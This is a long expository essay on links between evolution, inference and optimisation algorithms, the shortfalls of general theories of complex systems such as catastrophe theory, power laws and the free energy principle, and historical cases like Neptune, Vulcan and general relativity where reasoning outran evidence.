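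Selection in a sexual population begins by favouring variants that do well in combination with many variants of other genes. Suppose one gene has variants A and a, another has B and b, and each variant is present in half the population. The combination AB has a fitness of 1.03 and Ab has 0.98, while a has 1.01 with either B or b. AB is the best combination, but A averages only 1.005, so a becomes more common at first. B also spreads, because it does better than b when combined with A. Once B's share passes 60 per cent, A does better than a and starts to recover.

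Chastain and colleagues also showed that each gene in effect maximises a combination of its accumulated fitness and its entropy, so it keeps some diversity. Jaynes's method gives probabilities of nearly the same exponential form, with one divided by the temperature in place of the learning speed.

*Game changing mutation* argues that Chastain and colleagues did not show that the process in the game settles down or that fitness keeps rising. Papadimitriou believed that part of the purpose of sex is to carry out the algorithm, but according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014), he had not yet proved it mathematically. An equation for how sex changes gene frequencies does not by itself explain why sex evolved.

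#### Where the match fails

The replicator equation is more general than Bayes's rule because, as Harper pointed out, an organism's fitness can depend on the rest of the population. For example, a harmless fly that looks like a wasp does best while such flies are rare. In Bayes's rule, fitness corresponds to likelihood, such as the chance that a biased coin lands heads, which doesn't depend on how many people believe the coin is biased.

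Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, argues that natural selection matches Bayes's rule only when it acts alone in an infinite population. Mutation can create a type that did not exist before, whereas Bayes's rule keeps a hypothesis that starts with zero probability at zero. Iacovacci proves a formula that adds a mutation term to Fisher's formula for the change in average fitness. If a tenth of C's offspring in the table mutated into A, average fitness would rise by 0.29 instead of 0.36. He proposes treating each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control.

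With mutation included, the equations still resemble inference, but of a different kind. Iacovacci cites Akyıldız's *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), which connects them to hidden Markov models, used to track something that changes without being observed directly. Someone betting on a coin that may have been swapped between tosses has to allow for the swap as well as the last result, and mutation plays the same mathematical role as the swap.

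*The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* claims that the idea that genes are selected for working with many partners helped to motivate an advance that contributed to the sudden improvement of AI in 2012. The advance was dropout, which trains an artificial neural network while switching off some of its units at random, so that each unit has to be useful in many combinations. Dropout's inventors did mention the theory of sex as a motivation. But the theory served as an analogy that suggested an experiment, and training networks with dropout showed them that it worked.

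### From magnets to puzzles

A metal settles into a regular crystal of very low energy if it cools slowly, but keeps defects if it cools quickly. In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1983), Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi turned slow cooling into a method for solving problems such as laying out computer chips and planning round trips. The program makes a small random change to its current solution. It keeps any improvement, but accepts a change that makes things worse by an amount D with probability e^(−D/T), where T is an artificial temperature that the program gradually lowers.

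At a temperature of 4, the program accepts a change that is worse by 2 about 61 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1 it does so 14 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 about once in 22,000 tries. It can therefore escape a local optimum early on and settle on a solution later. The usual methods accepted only improvements and got stuck at local optima, and engineers still use the program's approach. Mathematicians soon proved that sufficiently slow cooling finds the global optimum with near certainty, but the required cooling is far too slow for practical use, as are the universal search methods of Levin and Hutter.

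The acceptance rule came from a 1953 paper on simulating fluids, and thirty years passed before anyone published its use for general optimisation. The Slovak physicist Vladimír Černý had the same idea independently. Neither discovery depended on new physical measurements. Slow computers may explain part of the delay, since the method needs a great many trials.

A second method came from spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the atoms push one another in conflicting directions, so no arrangement satisfies every interaction. A 3-SAT puzzle, with its on-off switches and lists of rules, has the same structure. As the number of rules per switch rises past about 4.27, random puzzles go from nearly always having a solution to almost never having one. Puzzles just below that point are especially hard to solve.

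In *Analytic and Algorithmic Solution of Random Satisfiability Problems* (2002), Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used spin-glass mathematics to explain why. Their calculations indicated that below this point the solutions separate into a huge number of clusters, which gives conflicting guidance to a search that changes a few switches at a time. Their algorithm, survey propagation, estimates how often each rule forces a switch into one position across the clusters. Suppose a rule lists three switches, and the second and third are forced against it in 50 and 40 per cent of clusters. If these are independent, the rule forces the first switch in 20 per cent of clusters. The algorithm updates these estimates from one another until they stop changing. It then sets the switch most strongly biased towards one position and repeats the process on the smaller puzzle that remains.

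Survey propagation, an algorithm derived from a theory of disordered magnets, solved random puzzles with 100,000 switches or more at about 4.2 rules per switch, where earlier search programs mostly failed. The physicists' calculations also predicted the number of rules per switch at which solutions run out. In 2015 Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved the corresponding prediction for puzzles whose rules each list a large enough number of switches, though their proof does not cover rules that list three. The only experiments involved were run on computers. The algorithm's advantage is largely confined to random puzzles, and other programs do better on puzzles that come from checking computer chips.

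### Optimality in living things

Barlow's rule for insect eyes, lens width d ≈ √(λR), comes from balancing two kinds of blur. If the two combine as independent errors do, the square of the total blur is

(d/R)² + (λ/d)².

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives d⁴ = λ²R², so d = √(λR), where R is the radius of the head and λ is the wavelength of light. At that width, a slightly wider lens increases one blur exactly as fast as it reduces the other. The same condition sets a shadow price, but here it balances two harms instead of two benefits.

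Bialek points out that we can also predict from the rule where it should fail. In dim light, wider lenses are better because they collect more light. When an insect turns fast, motion blurs the image anyway, so smaller lenses do not help. Large, slow insects that fly in bright sunshine should follow the rule most closely, and they broadly do.

The best-known attack on this way of thinking is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that form wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had put them there for the art. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are likewise by-products of how bodies grow, or accidents of history. They complained that when one story about a feature's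 usefulness failed, biologists invented another.

Bialek accepts Gould and Lewontin's criticism as a warning but not as a refutation, and notes that their paper has no equations and almost no numbers. He wants any claim of optimality to include a calculation of the limit and to concern a problem that is hard to solve. Many shapes would display a mosaic, but few would hold up a dome, so he regards the spandrels as a good solution to the harder problem. His standard would exclude the loose stories that Gould and Lewontin disliked, but also most features of most organisms, because nobody has calculated the limit for them.

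Motion detection in the blowfly is one case of a biological system working close to a physical limit. From the response of a single neuron, an observer can tell a movement of 0.12 degrees from one of 0.24 degrees about three-quarters of the time. The difference between those movements is about a tenth of the spacing between the fly's light receptors. Bialek and his colleagues used the noise in those receptors to calculate the best that any brain could do, and the neuron came within a factor of two of that limit for roughly the first 30 milliseconds of its response.

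Even this calculation leaves out the resources the fly uses. Bialek makes the same point about the human eye's ability to detect single particles of light. The cells that detect them are among the body's heaviest users of energy, and nobody knows how to weigh that energy use against the benefit of seeing in the dark, that is, nobody knows the shadow price of energy for the animal.

#### The shape of the landscape

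Variation is another reason to doubt that evolution has tuned organisms to an optimum. If it had, members of a species might be nearly identical, but the connections between neurons vary widely even in simple animals. Biologists picture performance as the height of a landscape, with a direction for every feature that can vary. If the landscape were rough with narrow peaks, like that of a spin glass, small changes would be disastrous and evolution would rarely find the highest peak, so this much variation would be strong evidence against optimality.

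Bialek and his colleagues calculated the landscapes of several systems and found long, nearly flat ridges. Suppose performance is 100 − 50a² − 0.005b², where a and b measure how far two features are from their best values. Raising a from 0 to 0.1 lowers performance by half a point, but b has to rise from 0 to 10 to lower it as much. In one model network of 100 neurons, the landscape was about 100,000 times steeper in some directions than in others. The group found similar ridges in models of a fly embryo, a nerve circuit in crabs, light receptors and image-recognition programs.

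To work out what this implies, Bialek assumes that features vary as much as they can while keeping a given average performance. Jaynes's method then gives a Boltzmann distribution, as in the physics of heat, with performance in place of negative energy. For a fixed amount of variation per feature, the average loss of performance is proportional to the number of directions times the geometric mean of their steepness. If every direction had a steepness of 1, that product would grow from 3 with three directions to 11 with eleven. If instead each direction is ten times flatter than the one before, starting from 1, the product falls from 0.3 to 0.00011. Organisms with many features can therefore differ a great deal and still all perform close to the best possible.

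Such ridges do not always appear. The pattern disappeared when the group trained an image-recognition program on randomly scrambled labels, so it seems to depend on the task. The answer to the objection also has a drawback, since chance alone can then come close to the best result, as in the retina. That leaves a more specific prediction, that features should vary freely along the ridges and very little across them. Biologists can test it only by measuring many features in the same animals. This claim is still much narrower than those of disputed theories such as the free energy principle, which are meant to cover all living things with a single quantity.

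### One principle for the algorithms themselves

Methods for finding an optimum vary widely, and the engineer I. Michael Ross has tried to derive many of them from a single principle. *On the Mathematics of the Natural Physics of Optimization* (Ross, 2026) treats an algorithm as a path from a first guess to a solution that must satisfy the conditions for an optimum, including those on the shadow prices. Ross then uses control theory, which engineers use to steer spacecraft, and its Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which grew out of the mathematics of least action.

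Someone using the theory chooses how to measure the current guess's distance from meeting the conditions, and how to measure the size of a step. Every step must reduce that distance, and the algorithm takes whichever step reduces it fastest.

Suppose the aim is to minimise ½(x² + 100y²), starting from x = 1 and y = 1, and the measure is half the squared steepness. With one rule for the size of a step, Ross's formula gives gradient descent, which goes straight downhill. Its direction is (−1, −100), almost entirely along y, so it makes little progress on x. With another rule, the formula gives Newton's method, whose direction, (−1, −1), points straight at the minimum.

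Ross derives several more elaborate methods in the same way, including sequential quadratic programming, a standard tool for problems with constraints, and Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which researchers had long found hard to explain. He also derives the Arrow–Hurwicz–Uzawa method, a continuous version of the price-setting procedure that Boyd describes. His equations show why that method can fail when the objective and constraints are linear, as they are for two managers with flat returns. When it fails, the requests and the price keep changing in response to each other without settling. Other mathematicians had already proved by conventional means that the method can fail in this way.

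Ross writes that the idea of so many algorithms coming from a few equations "sounds preposterous", but he thinks it is less surprising once one sees the derivation. His theory has more difficulty meeting the test that a principle should do more than rename existing methods. To get sequential quadratic programming, he defines the size of a step with the square of a matrix that already appears in that method. With so much freedom in the two choices, we should expect familiar algorithms to turn up. Ross acknowledges that nobody knows which algorithm a pair of choices will give until someone works it out. He also says that extending the central equations to problems with sharp corners is an open and formidable task.

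One of Ross's examples is sign descent, which uses only the direction of each slope, not its size. Engineers invented it to reduce the data that computers exchange while training AI models together, before Ross derived it from his theory. He also describes a new family of algorithms that the theory implies, but does not test them against existing ones. Someone still has to find a pair of choices that gives a faster method than those already in use.

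## General theories of complex systems that fell short

Ross's equations are about algorithms. Since the 1940s, other researchers have looked for principles that cover every system whose parts affect one another, including cells, brains and economies. None of their theories proved as general as they had hoped, though most produced narrower results that people still use.

### Cybernetics and general systems theory

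In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a goal and acts to close the gap. A delay can make feedback harmful. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold, and every ten seconds the person in it turns the tap to correct the error they felt ten seconds earlier. If each turn corrects half of that error, the water overshoots by 2.5 degrees and then settles, but if each turn corrects all of it, the water swings between 10 degrees too cold and 10 degrees too hot forever.

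Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow reasoned that if the brain guides the hand by feedback, some illness should cause swings like these when a patient reaches for a pencil. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who told them that doctors already knew of such a tremor, which often follows damage to a part of the brain called the cerebellum. Wiener and Bigelow had used mathematics developed for machines to correctly predict a symptom in patients.

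Telephone engineers had worked out much of the mathematics of feedback by the early 1930s, to stop amplifiers from howling. Wiener added a method of separating a signal from noise, which he developed during the Second World War to predict the paths of aircraft. Control engineers still use both, but the hope of a single science of machines, minds and societies faded. Wiener himself doubted that it would work for societies, because social conditions change before anyone has collected a long enough run of statistics.

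In *The History and Status of General Systems Theory*, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy argued that science had advanced by splitting problems into separate chains of cause and effect, each with only a few variables. This approach struggles when many variables interact, and it has trouble even with the motion of three bodies attracting one another. He wanted laws that would hold for any system, whatever it was made of. One of his examples was exponential growth, which describes both bacteria in a dish and the number of scientific papers. But knowing this does not let a biologist predict when the bacteria will run out of sugar.

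In *General systems theory*, the economist Kenneth Boulding supported the project but recognised from the start that a theory of everything would have almost no content, because "all we can say about practically everything is almost nothing". He hoped for theories general enough to connect fields but specific enough to be useful. General systems theory gave researchers in different fields a common vocabulary, but few new predictions.

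### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom built on a theorem about processes that settle where some quantity is as small or as large as possible and that are controlled by at most four factors. As those factors change smoothly, a resting point can suddenly disappear, and the process then jumps to another. Thom found that the behaviour near such a point takes one of only seven basic forms, called the elementary catastrophes.

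The cusp is the most widely used model in catastrophe theory. In this model, the state of a process, x, settles at a minimum of ¼x⁴ − ½bx² − ax, where a and b are the controlling factors. If b stays at 3 and a rises slowly from −3, x rises gradually to −1. When a reaches 2, that minimum vanishes and x jumps to 2. If a then falls, x declines gradually to 1, then drops to −2 when a reaches −2. When a is between −2 and 2, x has two possible resting points, and the history of the process determines which one it occupies.

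*Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 magazine article by the mathematician Christopher Zeeman, applied the cusp, a model of sudden change, to animal behaviour. A dog that is both angry and afraid may attack or flee, but rarely does anything in between. A fish near its nest turns on a larger invader at one distance from the nest and gives up a chase at another. Because the two jumps happen at different points, Zeeman predicted that the first distance would be shorter, which could be tested by measuring both. But he also claimed that a catastrophe must describe any process in which a continuous force has an abrupt effect, and he extended the theory to quarrels, stock markets and anorexia.

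Zeeman modelled the 1972 unrest at Gartree prison. He measured tension among the prisoners by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits, and alienation by adding up punishment and segregation. He then fitted the folded surface of the cusp catastrophe to the data.

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked this kind of work in 1977, and in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978) they concluded that many such models were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". The economist J. Barkley Rosser, in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003), accepts most of the criticism of the prison model, including that its variables were arbitrary and its statistical methods improper. The theorem also requires a quantity that the process minimises or maximises, and nobody has shown that a prison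 has one. Even if one exists, the theorem allows any smooth stretching of the axes, so a governor cannot use it to work out how much tension causes a riot.

Thom conceded in 1983 that the main criticism of the models' practical value was well founded, but Rosser thinks other researchers then abandoned catastrophe theory too completely. Zahler and Sussmann had rejected Zeeman's stock market model because some of its traders follow trends instead of forming rational expectations. That assumption became respectable after American share prices fell by 22 per cent on one day in October 1987. Rosser also cites a 1986 study that used the simplest catastrophe to work out how to get the most trout from the Great Lakes without causing a collapse.

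Catastrophe theory works best in engineering and physics, where people usually know what the process minimises, as when a compressed beam snaps from bending up to bending down. Even there, it can make wrong predictions. Zeeman rewrote an equation for liquids and gases as a cusp. The cusp implies that as a fluid warms towards its critical point, where liquid and gas become identical, the difference in their densities is proportional to the square root of the remaining temperature gap. When that gap shrinks to one-eighth of its size, the density difference should become about 2.8 times smaller, but in measurements that the chemist Edward Guggenheim compiled in 1945, it becomes only about 2 times smaller.

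### Sandpiles and power laws

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that many systems reach a critical point without anyone adjusting a parameter such as temperature. They called this self-organised criticality. In their best-known model, grains of sand fall one at a time on a grid. When a square holds four grains, it passes one to each neighbour, which may make the neighbours do the same. Grains at the edge fall off. The pile eventually reaches a state in which the next grain may move nothing or start an avalanche across the whole grid.

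The sizes of such avalanches roughly follow a power law. Doubling the size makes avalanches rarer by the same factor, say four, whether they are small or huge, so no size is typical. Bak thought the same mechanism might explain earthquakes, forest fires, extinctions and market crashes. But when Vidar Frette and colleagues built piles of rice in 1996, they found the predicted pattern with long grains but not with rounder ones, so the mechanism does not apply even to all piles of grains.

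Researchers often claimed a power law when their data formed a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Other distributions can look almost as straight, including the log-normal, which tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out a stricter procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). They fitted the best power law to each set of data, generated artificial data from that law, and counted how often the artificial data fitted at least as badly as the real data. If this happened less than a tenth of the time, they rejected the power law. They then compared the power law with rival distributions.

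"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" (2009) tested 24 data sets and found that 17 were consistent with a power law and 7 were not. The 7 included earthquakes and forest fires, two standard examples of self-organised criticality. This counts against a pure power law more than against Bak's mechanism, which predicts that the law breaks down for the largest events because no avalanche can be larger than the sandpile. A power law with a cut-off did fit both the earthquake and forest fire data better than a pure one.

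Clauset and his colleagues found truly convincing evidence for a power law in only one case, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. In nearly all the others, their tests could not rule out a log-normal distribution. The record of American blackouts, for example, contained 211 events, but only 59 were large enough for the fitted power law to apply. They doubted that any test could separate the two distributions without an extremely large data set. A much better statistician with the same 59 numbers would have the same problem, though someone who understood how blackouts spread might have another reason to prefer one distribution.

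In *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012), Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued that most reported power laws lacked statistical support, a convincing mechanism, or both. As a rule of thumb, they said a power law should hold across at least a hundredfold range on both axes. They added that many different processes produce power laws, so even a well-established one is not evidence of a universal cause.

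Similar claims about networks could have supported a useful cross-domain principle. A network is scale free if the number of links per member follows a power law, so that a few members have an enormous number. Diseases can almost always spread through random networks of this kind, so if most real networks were scale free, one result would apply to friendships, computers and much else. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) tested 927 sets of network data. Only 4 per cent showed the strongest evidence of being scale free, while 52 per cent showed the weakest possible evidence. A few biological and technological networks passed the strict tests, but social networks were at best weakly scale free.

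*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) defends the older view using a method from the physics of critical points. It takes random samples of different sizes from each network and checks whether the pattern changes with size as it should in a scale-free network. Many networks passed. Part of the disagreement is about how closely a network must follow a power law to count as scale-free. A looser definition includes more networks but supports fewer predictions about each.

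### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed perhaps the most ambitious theory of this kind. According to his free energy principle, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, such as a cell, behaves as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses and acting to keep its sensations unsurprising. Free energy has two parts, which measure how improbable the sensations are and how far the system's beliefs are from the correct ones.

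Suppose a predator is near a mouse 20 per cent of the time. The mouse hears a rustle 80 per cent of the time when the predator is near and 20 per cent of the time when it is not, so it hears one 32 per cent of the time. The surprise of a rustle is −ln 0.32, or 1.14. After a rustle, the correct probability that a predator is near is 50 per cent. If the mouse still behaves as if it were 20 per cent, the error in its belief adds 0.19 to the surprise, giving a free energy of 1.33. Updating the belief brings this down to 1.14, and moving somewhere quieter can reduce it further.

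An engineer could build a robot that works this way. Friston claims, more strongly, that inference of this kind follows from the physics of any system with a suitable boundary, known as a Markov blanket. A cell's membrane is the usual example. Some parts of the boundary carry influences inwards, as senses do, and others carry them outwards, as actions do.

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) showed that papers on the principle define the boundary between a system and its surroundings in two non-equivalent ways. One definition requires the inside and outside to affect each other only through the boundary. The other requires that, once the boundary's present state is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. A cell and its surroundings could meet the first requirement but not the second, because both may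 carry traces of what crossed the membrane a minute ago.

Biehl and colleagues also found a counterexample to the original argument's central theorem, which assumes that a system's beliefs depend only on its internal state. If the beliefs can also depend on the boundary, the theorem becomes trivially true, because one can define the beliefs as the correct answer. The conditions in one later version of the theory prevent the system's senses from directly influencing its internal state at all. The three researchers left open whether these problems can be fixed. Their objections do not affect models that assume from the start that an animal minimises free energy.

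In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the argument on roughly the simplest systems that could satisfy it, which had linear equations, random noise and weak links between the parts. The required conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases, where the system and its surroundings influenced each other symmetrically, as living things and their surroundings rarely do.

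The argument also replaces how a system actually changes with an average over all its possible histories, and the two can differ completely. In one of Aguilera and colleagues' examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point, while the average points away from it. They found that, for systems with weak links, the replacement was valid only if there was no noise and the system responded to its surroundings without affecting them.

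Defenders of the free energy principle made several replies. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted the relation between surprise and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted that much of the mathematics was correct and that the usual version of the principle does not suit some simple systems. He conjectured that a version describing whole paths, instead of states at one moment, would restore the principle's explanatory power.

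Other defenders think no experiment could refute the principle itself. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action, which is also a general description and does not tell anyone how to throw a ball. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats the comparison. The comparison is partly fair, since least action also needs a separate formula for each kind of system. But physicists have formulas that correctly predict the motion of balls and planets they have never seen. Biologists rarely have a comparable description of an animal's beliefs without inferring it from the behaviour they want to explain.

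The free-energy principle has helped people build specific models that experiments can prove wrong. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues stimulated rat neurons in a dish with signals that mixed two hidden sources. They fitted a free-energy model to the early responses, and it gave good predictions of how the network would change as the neurons learned to tell the sources apart. This supports their model of those neurons, but if the predictions had failed, they could have changed the model and kept the principle.

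### Flow and entropy production

In 1996 the engineer Adrian Bejan proposed the constructal law, according to which any flow system that lasts must change shape to give its currents easier access. He has applied it to rivers, lungs, trees and cities. The law does not define "access" in a way that covers all these cases, so anyone applying it has to choose what to measure in each one.

In 1926, Cecil Murray had addressed the narrower question of how wide blood vessels should be, given that the body uses energy both to pump blood and to maintain it. He concluded that the cube of a vessel's radius should equal the sum of the cubes of its branches' radii, so two equal branches should each be about 79 per cent as wide as their parent. Bejan's approach gives the same figure if someone specifies that the vessels minimise resistance to flow within a fixed total volume, but the figure comes from that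 specification and not from the constructal law alone.

The other proposal is that systems with a steady flow of energy settle into the state that produces entropy fastest. Suppose the tropics would be 80 degrees warmer than the poles if no heat flowed between them, and the gap narrows in proportion to the flow. Entropy production is roughly proportional to the flow times the remaining gap, so it is greatest when the flow has halved the gap to 40 degrees. In 1975 Garth Paltridge used this principle in a simple model of the Earth and got temperatures and heat flows close to the observed ones, without describing the winds or ocean currents.

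The calculation was impressive, but it also leaves out how fast the planet turns, which affects how much heat an atmosphere carries in detailed simulations. In 2003 Roderick Dewar tried to derive the principle of maximum entropy production from Jaynes's method of choosing probabilities, but other physicists found gaps in the derivation. By 2009 Dewar was presenting the principle as a way to draw predictions from physical assumptions. On that interpretation, a wrong prediction shows that an assumption is wrong or missing, so it cannot count against the principle.

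### Scope and content

A statement's content depends on what it rules out. Suppose each of ten systems stays within a different tenth of the possible outcomes. A statement about one system can rule out nine-tenths of the outcomes, but a statement that must be true of all ten and ignores their differences cannot rule out any.

Shadow prices and least action avoid this problem because they produce a specific prediction from a description of each system. The method of calculation is general, but it works only if people can obtain the description independently. Feedback theory has the same strength, since an engineer who measures a delay and the size of each correction can predict whether a system will settle.

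The broader theories usually lost either scope or content when applied to difficult cases. Catastrophe theory kept its content where people could identify the quantity being minimised, which excluded most of Zeeman's social examples. Friston's defenders and Dewar kept their principles' scope by treating them as methods of description or inference.

### Two explanations for the failures

One explanation, which fits the limits view, is that the principles do not exist. Cells, markets and rivers may have little in common beyond what researchers already know, in which case a better mind would also produce statements that were false or nearly empty. The other is that the principles exist but people could not reason well enough to find them. Half a dozen famous theories are a small sample, and people tend to remember the ones with the boldest claims.

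The critical point of a fluid gives some support to the second explanation. By the end of the 1940s, physicists had good reason to doubt the square-root rule that the cusp implies, because Guggenheim's measurements and Lars Onsager's exact solution of a simplified magnet both contradicted it. But they could not calculate the combined effect of fluctuations at every scale until Kenneth Wilson worked out how in the early 1970s. His method explains the factor of about 2 and why certain magnets follow the same law as fluids. This general law was there to be found for more than twenty years, but finding it took new mathematics, and it applies only close to a critical point.

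Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a reasoner records from several fields and withholding another field. The reasoner would have to predict how the withheld systems behave and state in advance where its principle should fail. If stronger reasoners did steadily better with the same records, weak human reasoning would be the more likely explanation. If they improved within each field but could not apply any principle to the withheld one, there might be few general principles to find.

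A lack of progress could also mean that the records were too poor, as with the 59 blackouts. Researchers could check this by running the same test on equally short and noisy records from simulated systems built to share a known law. If the reasoner found the laws in the simulated records but none in the real ones, that would be good evidence that the real systems share no law of similar complexity.

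## Where reasoning ran ahead of evidence in the history of science

A set of observations can be too small to identify a law, however good the reasoner. Suppose a million laws are equally likely and exactly one is true. Each yes-or-no observation rules out at most half of the remaining laws on average, so it takes about 20 observations to identify the true one.

Some rival laws predict the same results, so scientists cannot choose between them by making more observations. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz held that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide its effects. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 did not need the ether. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out that the two theories at first explained the known data about equally well. Physicists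 came to prefer Einstein's because it was simpler and led to further discoveries.

In other cases a measurement could settle the question, but nobody has made it. William Farr, who compiled England's health statistics, found that in London's cholera outbreak of 1849 the death rate fell steadily with height above the Thames. He blamed bad air that collected in low places. But people in low districts also drank dirtier water, and his figures fitted both explanations. During the next outbreak, in 1854, the physician John Snow looked at streets served by two water companies and found out which one supplied each house. There were 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the company that drew its water from the polluted part of the river, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the other. A better reasoner might have thought of Snow's question while reading Farr's figures, but could not have answered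 it from them.

### What a preference for simple laws adds

The count changes if some laws are more likely than others from the start. Suppose the simplest of the million laws has a one-in-eight chance of being true, and the rest share the remaining seven-eighths equally. If the simplest law fits 10 observations, each of which eliminates half of its remaining rivals, its probability rises above 99 per cent, although nearly a thousand rivals still fit. If all the laws had started with equal chances, its probability would be about one in a thousand.

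That confidence is justified only if simple laws are true so often. Newton assumed they were, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes his rule that "Nature is simple" and does without superfluous causes. According to *The stages of scientific evolution according to Dorothy Wrinch*, Wrinch and her colleague Harold Jeffreys argued that scientists are right to try straight lines before more complicated curves, and that simplicity can be measured. One reason to try straight lines first is that a formula with ten adjustable numbers can usually fit any ten data points, so a good fit is no evidence for it. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers and could easily have missed the points. This is a reason to distrust complicated formulas that fit, but not a reason to think the world is simple.

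Einstein believed that the success of simple theories justified preferring them. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, gives two reasons to doubt this. Mathematicians often rework their methods after a discovery until the new law looks simple, as they did with quantum mechanics. People are also more likely to find simple laws, so textbooks would be full of them even if most true laws were complicated.

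*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) suggests why the preference for simple laws may have worked in physics. Events at very different scales often have little effect on one another, so an astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit without knowing about its atoms. In much of chemistry and biology the scales are harder to separate, and there may be no simple law to find. An intelligence that learned from physics to prefer simple laws could therefore be badly overconfident about how cells work.

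### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from its calculated position, a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed Newton's law of gravity was correct and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. His data went back to 1690, when an astronomer recorded Uranus as a star. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at the predicted place and found Neptune within one degree of it.

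Le Verrier found Neptune by calculation, but his result was partly lucky, since he made the planet about twice as heavy as it is and placed its orbit too far from the Sun. The evidence to confirm the planet's existence had already been recorded. Observers in Paris had logged Neptune as a star on 8 and 10 May 1795, in slightly different positions, and had treated the difference as an error. A reader of their notebooks could have noticed that the star had moved, if they had known which of nearly 50,000 stars to check.

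In 1859 Le Verrier used the same reasoning on Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun slowly moves around the Sun, and the pull of the known planets left 38 arcseconds a century of this movement unexplained. Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43, about the apparent width of a two-centimetre coin 100 metres away. Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter was orbiting closer to the Sun than Mercury. When a country doctor reported a dark spot crossing the Sun's face, Le Verrier accepted it as a planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, including during total eclipses, but it does not exist.

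When a theory and an observation disagree, scientists can propose an unseen object or change the theory. An unseen planet explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, although some astronomers had suspected that Newton's law of gravity failed at great distances. Le Verrier's success in predicting that planet gave him good reason to expect that another would explain Mercury's orbit. But this time Newton's law was wrong, and he could not have discovered that by reasoning alone.

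### Two predictions by Dirac

In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that was consistent with both quantum mechanics and special relativity. In relativity, a particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m satisfy

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴,

where c is the speed of light. A particle at rest can therefore have an energy of +mc² or −mc². Physicists had normally discarded the negative answer, but quantum mechanics allowed electrons to jump to it. Dirac suggested that almost all the negative-energy states were already full, and that an empty one would behave like a particle with a positive charge.

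Dirac first identified the particle his theory implied as the proton. Other physicists showed that it had to have the same mass as the electron, while a proton is about 1,800 times heavier, and in 1931 Dirac predicted a new particle, now called the positron. Carl Anderson saw it in photographs of cosmic rays the following year, though he had not set out to test Dirac's idea.

In the same 1931 paper, Dirac showed that quantum mechanics allows isolated magnetic poles, such as a north pole without a south pole. If even one existed, it would explain why electric charge always comes in equal units. Dirac thought it would be surprising if none existed, but nobody has confirmed one. Both of his predictions are elegant, but the positron was hard to avoid in an equation that already matched measurements of hydrogen, while the theory only permitted isolated magnetic poles.

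### Einstein's route to general relativity

Einstein started general relativity from the old observation that all objects fall at the same rate, which makes gravity look just like the acceleration of a spaceship. He wanted a theory that treated the two alike and extended relativity to accelerated motion. The theory also had to conserve energy and momentum and agree with Newton's law where gravity was weak.

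In 1912 Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann told him about a branch of mathematics that Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out in 1901. It lets physicists write equations that keep the same form whichever coordinates they use for space and time. Norton uses Einstein's Zurich notebook of 1912 and 1913 to describe how he then worked. Sometimes Einstein started with equations that met the physical requirements and checked whether they had the right mathematical form, and at other times he started with the mathematics and checked the physics.

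The two approaches seemed to conflict because Einstein wrongly assumed that weak gravity must leave space perfectly flat, which excluded the equations he needed. He instead chose equations that met his physical requirements and spent more than two years defending them. In September 1915 he realised that they did not treat rotation as he had thought. He returned to the equations suggested by the mathematics and presented the final version on 25 November, when the mathematician David Hilbert was close to the same result.

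The new theory explained Mercury's motion. It predicts that the point nearest the Sun should advance in each orbit by an angle, in radians, of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, and a and e describe the size and shape of the orbit. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives the missing 43 arcseconds without any number that Einstein could adjust.

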